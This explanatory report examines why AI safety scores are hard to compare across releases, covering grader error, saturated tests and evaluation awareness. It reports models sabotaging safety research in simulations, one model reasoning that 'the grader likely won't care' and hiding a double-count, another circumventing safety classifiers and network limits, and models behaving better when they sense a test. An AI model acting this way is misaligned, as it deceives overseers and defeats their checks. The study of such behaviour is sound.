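Publishing the old rate would not necessarily make the comparison valid. A "violation" might be a bad answer to an ordinary user's question, while a "successful attack" might mean that one of ten reworded requests succeeded. The first developer's tests could also include many harmless prompts, which would keep its violation rate low even if the model handled the harmful ones badly.

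Google DeepMind reports its scores slightly differently, as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance", which seems to mean percentage points. In that case, a two-point improvement could be a fall in violations from 2.1% to 0.1% or from 40% to 38%. The first would cut violations by a factor of 21, and the second by only a twentieth.

Developers that publish rates also use relative figures. OpenAI reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour than Sol in simulated coding work, and describes such behaviour as very rare overall. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer classifier blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40%. If nearly all blocks were of these two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's were for cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55).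 But these percentages don't show whether the classifiers on Fable 5.1 blocked one request in 100 or one in 10,000.

The same result can also sound trivial or dramatic depending on which rate is reported. The change in Astra's internal prompt injection score can be described as a 3.7% increase in attacks resisted or a 94% decrease in attacks that succeed.

When a developer runs two models on the same test at the same time, the relative change may be more trustworthy than either model's absolute rate, because mistakes that affect both models equally partly cancel out. Absolute rates can also mislead. OpenAI chose hard cases for its tests of harmful requests, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Google's method is reasonable for judging whether Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro, but it can't show whether either model is safe enough, or safer than Claude.

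### Saturated tests and their replacements

Even successive system cards from the same developer can be hard to compare, because tests stop being useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless answers to 99.78% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, so its successors could gain at most 0.22 percentage points. Researchers call such a test saturated. A tester would need about 21,000 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that a new model had halved the remaining failures. About 200 requests per model would be enough on a harder test that the old model fails 20% of the time.

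Refusal rates on harmless requests may still distinguish models that score about the same on harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of the harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is more informative than another hundredth of a percentage point on the harmful requests would be.

Anthropic added harder safeguard tests in its card for Opus 4.6. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use, after its standard tests became "relatively saturated". It dropped two older prompt injection tests from the Astra card for the same reason. It may soon drop another, since Astra scored 99.99% on the test of whether a user can override a developer's instructions.

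Anyone who overlooks such a change may mistake it for a change in the models. The scores Anthropic has published on its general test of harmful requests seem to show a steady decline.

| Release | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78% |
| Opus 4.6 | about 99.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% |

Anthropic changed its test for harmful answers between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so the two models' rates are not directly comparable, though the measured rate rose 17-fold. According to *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged two categories on child safety. Anthropic found Opus 5 weakest on two of the subjects affected by these changes, illegal drugs and disordered eating. Illegal drugs also account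 for most of Opus 5.5's slight decline.

Adding a single category to a test can change the average score substantially. Suppose a test has 16 categories of equal weight, and a model scores 99.24% on 15 of them. A score of about 77% on the sixteenth would lower the average to 97.84%, a drop as large as the whole gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This example only shows how large the effect could be. If Anthropic ran both models on the new categories, the gap is a difference between the models. Some of the decline is probably real, because Opus 5 also did worse than Opus 4.8 when Anthropic compared them directly.

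When a developer changes its tests, it can keep results comparable across releases by running the older model on the new test. For the Opus 5 release, Anthropic introduced a test made up of multi-turn conversations about elections and also ran Opus 4.8 on it. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests when it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, and it published Astra's results on the revised tests too. Anthropic based its claim that Sonnet 5 is more resistant to prompt injection partly on a new benchmark, so readers can't fully check that claim against the figures in Sonnet 4.6's card.

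Rerunning an old model doesn't make all scores comparable. OpenAI says that its comparison scores may come from later versions of a model than the one it launched, so the GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may behave differently from the Sol in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because it changes its policies, graders and data over time.

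Harder tests can also be unfair to older models. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models were handling badly. If a new model failed just as often in general use but on different requests, it would score better on this test without being safer. A random sample of conversations would avoid this problem, but most of the conversations would be too easy to reveal much.

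System cards sometimes change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original run. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore note which version they used.

### The reasons for changing tests or leaving things out

Saturation is a good reason to replace a test, and the one developers give most often. Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instructions, for a different reason. It argued that businesses should worry more about indirect attacks, which arrive in documents and web pages. VentureBeat accepts the argument but notes that the change makes it harder to compare results between years. Anthropic could have kept the old measure alongside the new one for a release or two.

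Google has given less explanation for publishing so little. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The card it later published lacked key results, including red-teaming results, according to the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston. He told Fortune that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to hold back results until the model was no longer a "preview". According to the AI Agent Index, a survey hosted at MIT, Google reported generally fewer policy violations than for the previous generation but gave no absolute numbers.

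Google DeepMind promised "more essential information" in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) than in earlier cards. Google describes its cards as "simple, structured overviews", which may be the main reason they are short. But a table of rates would be about as long as a table of changes, and Google needs the rates to calculate the changes.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

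In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison by testing each other's models. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their findings that August.

The two companies made some test conditions more alike. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other, so the results reflect the models more than those safeguards. Each also compared both companies' models on the same tests. OpenAI mostly ran the Claude models with reasoning on, and labelled the results when it turned reasoning off.

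OpenAI found that the Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini but were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse. The results don't give a simple ranking of the companies, because OpenAI's models differed from one another in Anthropic's tests.

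OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests in the exercise. OpenAI ran jailbreak tests and Anthropic simulated misuse, so neither set of results can confirm the other. The published findings also include a warning against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them much better.

A developer's own safety tests can favour its models or a rival's. If it builds a test around its own models' failures, as OpenAI later did with its Production Benchmarks, a rival's models will tend to look better than they should. If the test instead resembles the attacks the developer trains against, its own models have the advantage. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell which bias is larger. Testing with attacks that neither company had seen before would avoid both biases.

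## The same answers scored by different graders

In most safety studies, an AI model decides whether each answer is harmful. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four such graders with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One grader was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models, which Gao asked whether each answer complied with the harmful request.

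| Grader | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

Gao reports the first column, usually called recall, and the other two can be calculated from the published figures. Depending on the grader, the attack success rate for the same 596 answers ranges from 3% to 53%.

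Better graders would probably disagree less. Gao used small free models, didn't tune the prompt, and left the strongest commercial models for later work. The classifier, by contrast, had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this set of answers to validate it.

The choice of grader can also change which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based grader put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader based on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

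### How grader errors change a success rate

Let α be the true share of harmful answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the grader labels harmful, which is the same thing as recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. With one answer per request, the grader's correct catches make up TPR · α of all answers, and its false alarms make up FPR · (1 − α). Adding them gives

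expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

When harmful answers are rare, the false alarms dominate. Suppose the HarmBench classifier keeps the error rates from Gao's test, and the true rate falls from 10% on an old release to 5% on a new one. The classifier will report about 24% and 20%, so a halving looks like a drop of a sixth. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still score 16%. (Real tests probably do better than this, because a flat refusal is easy to recognise.)

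This error at least treats both releases alike. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. Two models both truly fail half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. These error rates produce that result:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
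| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Out of 100 answers from Model A, the grader correctly flags 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flags 8 of the 50 harmless ones, for a measured success rate of 46%. For Model B, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, for a rate of 60%. The grader is 80% accurate on both models because the extra correct flags offset the extra false alarms, but both raise Model B's measured success rate. A paper that reports only its grader's accuracy therefore can't rule out this problem.

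### Why a fixed grader errs differently on a new release

The same grader can treat even closely related models differently. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular graders on more than five million answers and found model-specific gaps of up to 24% between the two graders across four models derived from Mistral 7B. Successive releases from one developer may well differ more than those four models did.

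Answer length is one likely reason. Gao's graders read only the first 512 tokens, so they would miss anything harmful that came later, and a release that writes longer answers would look safer. HarmBench's developers found that measured success rates fall as models write more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite this finding and suspect the graders are at fault, because extra text shouldn't make a harmful answer harmless unless it takes back what came before. Huang and colleagues blame irrelevant material for many grading mistakes, and designed JailMeter to remove it before judging the rest.

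Graders differ on whether a partial answer counts as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is complete. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) counts an answer with some relevant information as harmful even if it is incomplete and full of caveats. Suppose an old release answers 20 of 100 harmful requests in full and refuses the rest, while a new one answers 5 in full and 30 in part. The attack success rate falls from 20% to 5% under the first rule and rises from 20% to 35% under the second. A change like OpenAI's move to safe completions could produce this disagreement.

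Some answers open with a refusal and then help anyway. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of answers that the graders had correctly called harmful, without changing the rest. The three general-purpose models changed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts to "harmless", although the highest figure comes from only 16 answers. The HarmBench classifier changed 0.4%. The added sentence also misled a human annotator on two of 80 altered answers. If a new release starts apologising before it complies, its measured attack success rate could fall sharply with no change in the harm.

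Graders can also label safe responses as harmful. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, both a rule-based grader and GPT-4 often did this with Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely, but rarely with other models' safe responses.

The evidence is more mixed on whether graders favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT graders tend to give higher scores to answers from models in their own family, but it measured general quality rather than safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns of a conflict of interest when a developer's model grades safety-filtered versions of itself. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, looked for this favouritism and found no strong pattern.

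*MHSafeEval* (2026) found none in mental-health conversations either. It had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same answers, and they agreed on 62% of those from a Gemini model, 60% of those from GPT-3.5 and 41% of those from Llama 3.1. Family loyalty can't explain the low figure for Llama, which is related to neither grader. But a spread from 41% to 62% is what we would expect if at least one grader's error rates depend on who wrote the answer. (It could also arise if some models simply gave more harmful answers than others.)

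### Correcting the success rate

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for Model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for Model B, so the false gap disappears.

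To find the TPR and FPR, people have to label a sample of answers from each release. Suppose a tester measures the error rates on Model A and reuses them for Model B. The corrected rate for Model B is then (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73. The true difference between the models is zero, but this correction widens the measured gap from 14 points to 23.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reuse is safe if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when they also depend on something else. In that study, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Mistral Large graded their answers. It graded for correctness rather than harm, but the mathematics is the same.

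| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave the wrong winner with high confidence. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. The grader was too inaccurate, since its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

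The correction divides by the difference between the rates at which the grader flags harmful and harmless answers, so any error in the ASR or the FPR has a larger effect on the corrected rate as those two rates get closer. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, the difference is about 0.05, so one point of error in the ASR becomes 19 points in the corrected rate. Even if the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, sampling noise on 596 answers would leave a margin of about 26 points either way. If the two rates are equal, the correction is undefined because its denominator is zero.

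Fiedler also tried a method that gives more weight to the human labels when the grader is bad. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. When a grader is this bad, the sensible response is to make a weaker claim or find a better grader.

In an example from Lee and colleagues with the same TPR (0.90) and FPR (0.30) as for Model B, the correction needs about 200 labels to bring the interval under 10 points. But the raw score in that example is 0.30, which corrects to exactly zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. For Model B's reported rate of 0.60, the same method needs roughly 640 labels, half of them on harmful answers. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand, which takes much less work and would catch a badly wrong grader, but could miss smaller errors. With 50 harmful answers from each release,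 for example, a difference in TPR between 0.76 and 0.90 would fall just short of statistical significance.

Labelling is harder for robust releases because harmful answers are rarer. If a release gives harmful answers 2% of the time, people would have to read about 16,000 answers to find 320 harmful ones. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. People judged 78% of these 6,642 answers harmless. This measures the grader's false alarms but not how much harm it missed. Labelling only flagged answers also leaves out the easy refusals, which helps explain why the HarmBench classifier, 90% accurate in Gao's test, was right only 45% to 58% of the time on some of Schwinn's balanced samples.

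Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the grader's precision (the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful). This works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the ASR from 53% to 44% when the true rate is 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini it lowers the ASR from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate, because that grader mostly errs by missing harmful answers, a limit Gao acknowledges. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. The classifier's precision of 0.835 in Gao's test would drop to about 0.24 on a release that truly fails 5% of the time, even with the same TPR and FPR, so testers can't reuse a precision figure from an old release on a safer one.

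### When the grader changes between releases

Testers often replace their grader when a better one comes out, and the developer of a commercial grader may update it without asking them. If a team grades the old release with the HarmBench classifier and the new one with Phi-3.5-mini, the rate can fall from 53% to 36% even if both releases gave the same answers.

Switching to a better grader can also hide progress. Suppose the old release truly fails 45% of the time, but the team uses Qwen2.5-7B and reports 8%. The new release truly fails 10% of the time, but the team has switched to the HarmBench classifier, which reports 24%. The reported failure rate triples even though the true rate falls by more than three quarters. Using graders from the same family doesn't guarantee consistent scores either, as the κ of 0.15 between the two Llama graders in the Gemma study suggests.

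If the team has kept the old answers, it can easily fix this by running the new grader on both releases' answers. It can also run the new grader on answers that people have already labelled, which gives the grader's error rates without any more human work. This only removes the differences caused by switching graders. The new grader may still make different errors on each release, so the team needs labelled answers from both.

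### What a panel of graders can repair

Some studies have several graders vote on each answer. One comparison of three Claude releases used five. Voting helps when graders make random mistakes independently, since the others can outvote the one that is wrong, and it dilutes any single model's favouritism. Giving better graders more weight can also help. In *CAREBench*, a weighted panel agreed with people slightly more than an unweighted one did (κ = 0.55 against 0.50).

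But a majority vote can't make up for graders that mostly miss harm. If the three general-purpose models in Gao's test made independent errors, a majority of them would catch only about 15% of harmful answers, far fewer than Phi-3.5-mini catches alone. If a flag from any one of the three were enough, they would catch 73%, but they would also wrongly flag 14% of harmless answers. The voting rule therefore has to stay the same across releases too.

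Graders' errors usually aren't independent. If *k* graders have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · ρ)

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine graders, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. At that correlation even a thousand graders would be worth fewer than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) got 3.51 for a panel of ten, and found that mixing model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

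Neither panel seems to have been grading harm, but Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem with safety graders. On some requests, their four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. So if every grader on a panel treats an opening apology as a sign of a safe answer, they will all misgrade harmful answers from a release that apologises first, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

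### What counts as harm

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but those labels depend on a definition of harm. Huang and colleagues list the definitions used in seven jailbreak studies. One study counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, another counts answers that respond directly to the request, and a third counts answers that break OpenAI's usage policy. Two careful teams using different definitions could label the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

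The requests can also be flawed. The published set of 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined includes a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Its adult content category was one of the categories in which models "failed" 80% to 94% of the time with no attack. Several of the political requests ask whether the model *can* do something, which isn't the same as asking it to. One of the two that Chouldechova and colleagues judged plainly fine asks whether the model can write policy proposals for a candidate's campaign, and Llama 3 replied by asking for more details.

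Beyer and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in AdvBench, another popular set, which includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries. OpenAI has also revised its usage policy several times since the set of 160 came out, so the set may no longer match the current policy.

Harmless requests in a harmful set are especially misleading when a new release refuses less. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are actually harmless.

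| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Harmless requests answered | 15 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Reported ASR | 25% | 33% |

The new release is better in both rows, yet it scores as easier to attack. Even a perfect grader would produce this result if instructed to count every answered request as a successful attack. Someone has to read the requests first and move the harmless ones to a separate over-refusal test, where answering them counts in the model's favour.

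Beyer and colleagues would go further and keep only requests that most or all developers consider harmful. This makes comparisons between developers fairer, but it removes many of the borderline requests that most clearly show a change in refusal policy. When comparing two releases from the same developer, it may be better to keep those requests and report their results separately.

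## Models that recognise the test: evaluation awareness in recent Claude and OpenAI models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and even a perfect grader can judge only the answers given in the test. If newer releases recognise tests more often, their scores can improve while their behaviour outside tests stays the same.

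Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of test scenarios when it doesn't recognise the test, and in 2% when it does. If it recognises a share *q* of the scenarios, then

measured rate = *q* · 2% + (1 − *q*) · 20%

| | Tests recognised | Harmful if recognised | Harmful if not | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 10% | 2% | 20% | 18.2% |
| New release, same behaviour | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
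| New release, worse behaviour | 50% | 2% | 30% | 16% |

The measured rate falls by 40% from the first row to the second, though neither conditional rate changes. In the last row, the new release does harm 50% more often than the old one when it takes the situation to be real, yet it still scores better.

The old release's score of 18.2% is close to the 20% we would expect in real use. Recognition would also have little effect on a comparison if it stayed constant. For example, two releases with the same behaviour that both recognised half of the scenarios would both score 11%. The comparison becomes misleading when recognition changes between releases, which can happen without any training on published test prompts, because a model can recognise a kind of scenario it has never seen.

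### What models write, and what they can tell when asked

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Testers can also show the model transcripts and ask which are tests. AISI did both with Claude Opus 4.6, in simulations designed to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card.

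| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of two transcripts | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single transcript as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Awareness fell by about four fifths on the first measure and rose on the other two. Someone who read only the reasoning would have trusted Opus 4.6's scores more than its predecessors', though they probably deserved less trust. But the lower rows measure whether a model can spot a test when asked to look for one, and it may not be looking the rest of the time.

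How often a model mentions a test also depends on the test. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for signs of misalignment, tried early versions of the same model and found that they often said they were being tested. It declined to give a formal assessment because it didn't think its results would be much evidence either way. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing the system prompt's instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

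Further training alone can make a model's outputs mention being tested more often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two open models, OLMo 3 and 3.1, which differ only in that 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Outputs from 3.1 mention being tested roughly twice as often.

The rate at which Claude models mention being tested has both risen and fallen between recent releases. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. A month later, Opus 5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 did, over about 3,200 simulated sessions per model. Anthropic says it is unclear why.

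AISI's results for Opus 5 aren't comparable with those in the table above, because AISI had changed its scenarios to make them more realistic, and had also changed the prompts it used for the direct question. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test 9.8% of the time and picked the simulated transcript out of a pair 95% of the time. Opus 4.6's figures under the earlier methods were 2.3% and 80%. AISI did rerun several older models with the new methods. It also started each model partway through a transcript in which the model was already compromising safety research, and recorded how often the model actively continued.

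| | Picks out the simulated transcript | Continues the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

The model that was best at recognising simulations also behaved best, which raises the concern that it behaved well because it knew it was being tested. But Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 17 times as often as Opus 4.8, even though the two were about equally good at recognising simulations, so something other than recognition must account for much of the variation.

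Mythos 5 carried on in 13.6% of samples, and Opus 5 in two of 1,482. For recognition alone to explain this drop, Opus 5 would have to miss the test in no more than about 1% of samples, assuming that both models always stop when they recognise the test and behave identically when they don't. That seems unlikely, but AISI doesn't rule it out. It says it can't be confident that good results on its tests represent behaviour in deployment.

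Excluding transcripts where a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the two releases with identical behaviour in the first table mention the test in only a fifth of the cases where they recognise one. Among the remaining transcripts, the harmful rate is 18.5% for the old release and 12% for the new one, so most of the false improvement remains.

### Reading awareness from the activations

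A model can recognise a test without saying so, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that estimates one property from these numbers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models using pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a test question as more test-like than an ordinary chat message more than 70% of the time.

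The same models rarely mentioned being tested, and a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe also didn't predict which prompts would produce a remark about testing. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and a random direction did better for four of the six models. A tester who switched from counting remarks to using a probe would therefore be measuring something else. It might not be purely awareness, since ordinary chats and test questions differ in other ways that a probe could pick up.

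For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript of a blackmail test and counted the transcript as showing unspoken awareness of the test if the oracle's description of any one token suggested it. The rate was very high, but this counting rule is generous, since independent false alarms on 1% of tokens would flag about 39% of transcripts. The rate fell substantially when Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's representation of being tested, so false alarms can't explain all of the flagged transcripts.

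Anthropic used a similar tool on an early version of Opus 5 that was auditing expenses, with a prompt that didn't mention grading. The model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap. At the same point, the tool decoded the thought that "the grader likely won't care", and the final report gave the double-counted total without a note. Anthropic ran this analysis on transcripts that its monitors had already flagged as concerning, so it doesn't show how common such thoughts are. But here the model was apparently thinking about a grader and did worse work, so recognising a test can lower a score as well as raise it.

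### Suppressing the sense of being tested

None of these measures shows that recognition changes behaviour. To test that, researchers record a model's activations on paired prompts, one saying that it is being tested and one saying that it isn't. They use the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and shift the activations away from "test" along it while the model works. Anthropic tried four such directions on Opus 4.6, with unrelated directions as controls. One, which contrasted a simulated test with a conversation, clearly reduced verbalised evaluation awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated sessions.

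With that direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did in its normal state. But Anthropic suppressed awareness only in Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.5 might have got worse by as much or more under the same intervention. The comparison therefore does not show that Opus 4.6 only looks as safe as its predecessor because it recognises tests.

Sonnet 4.5's results are more suspect. According to the Opus 4.6 card, evaluation awareness increased dramatically on alignment tests during Sonnet 4.5's training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the features that had grown most. Suppressing some of them, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", reduced spoken awareness and increased misaligned behaviour towards the level of the previous model, Sonnet 4. Part of the measured improvement between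 the two releases may therefore have depended on Sonnet 4.5 recognising the test.

The reverse result is more reassuring, even when only one model's awareness is suppressed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview with suppression still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. If suppression worked, the newer model's advantage didn't depend on recognising the test. But suppression may have been incomplete, since on Opus 4.6's blackmail test it nearly eliminated spoken awareness while silent awareness stayed fairly high.

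Suppressing evaluation awareness can also change other behaviour. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They located the neurons whose activity differs most when the model writes about being tested, and held them at their usual level for other text. The model then almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested. Holding 30,000 neurons this way also lowered refusals of harmful requests from 56.5% to 46.4% on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test even before the intervention. Doing the same to random neurons lowered refusals only to 54.5%.

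They then repeated the intervention while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, and about half of the lost refusals came back, so roughly half of the effect came from damaging refusal itself. The missing remarks about tests accounted for only 4% to 10%, an estimate compatible with zero. At most 39% to 47% came from weaker silent awareness. These shares are for one model and one method, and Anthropic's directions may overlap with refusal more or less than these neurons do. Still, higher compliance under suppression doesn't necessarily show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

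### Plain harmful requests

Developers want a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent whether the request is a test or real. If the model refuses equally often in both cases, the two conditional rates in the formula are equal and the share of recognised tests drops out. Recognition should matter more for tests of sabotage or deception, where a model with bad aims would have a reason to behave well only when watched.

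The results for Opus 4.6 don't fit this neatly. Suppression most affected cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, while rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. One possible explanation is damage to refusal, of the kind found in QwQ-32B. Another, offered by Anthropic, is that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, a real criminal's request could raise the same suspicion and also be refused.

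*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) has more direct evidence, from the open model Qwen3-32B. Where the model's reasoning treated a request as a test of its boundaries and then moved on, it refused 75.1% of the time. Where it saw a test of its abilities, it refused 44.9% of the time. But most of that gap probably comes from the requests, since a more alarming one is more likely to prompt both the remark and the refusal. When the researchers cut the remark and let the model continue without it, refusals were only 3.9 points lower for boundary remarks and 0.8 points lower for ability remarks, the latter within the noise. (They compared only continuations that didn't return to the subject, which may bias the result.)

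If the share of responses with boundary remarks rose from 10% to 50%, and each remark raised the chance of refusal by 3.9 points, the overall refusal rate would rise by 1.6 points, far less than the 32-point gap OpenAI announced between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on cybersecurity jailbreaks. The calculation leaves out awareness that a model doesn't state, and a study by AISI and the company Goodfire concluded that stated awareness inflates the measured safety of open models. For single harmful requests, test recognition is probably a smaller confound than the filters or the grader. It is a much bigger concern for tests of what an agent does on its own initiative, including AISI's supply-chain scenarios for Astra.

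### Checking tests against real use

The most direct remedy is to make the test look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt. An unreleased model responds in simulated conversations that start from records of real ones, and its responses are used to predict how often it will misbehave after release. The rate of evaluation awareness in these simulations was much closer to the rate in production traffic than the rate in traditional tests was. The predictions were also more accurate than those from deliberately difficult production conversations, especially for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by half or more. Outsiders can still get informative results by starting from public chat collections instead of private logs.

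This approach works best for common problems. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Past conversations, like the old attacks replayed on Gemma, also can't include the jailbreaks that people will develop against the new release.

Developers can also compare a model's test results with its behaviour in use. For Opus 5, the two don't match very well. In Anthropic's simulated sessions, Opus 5 was better aligned than Mythos 5 on nearly every core measure, and in AISI's sabotage test the gap was very large. But when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and in a few cases to access services illegitimately, at a rate "comparable to that of Mythos 5". This could be because Opus 5 recognised the tests, because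 the tests and the monitoring counted different behaviours, or because the problem is rare. Both rates were under 0.01% of monitored responses, and routine office work offers few opportunities for sabotage.

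## Three Claude releases under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) avoids several of the problems in the earlier cases. Franco attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests, and the same five graders judged the results. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst.

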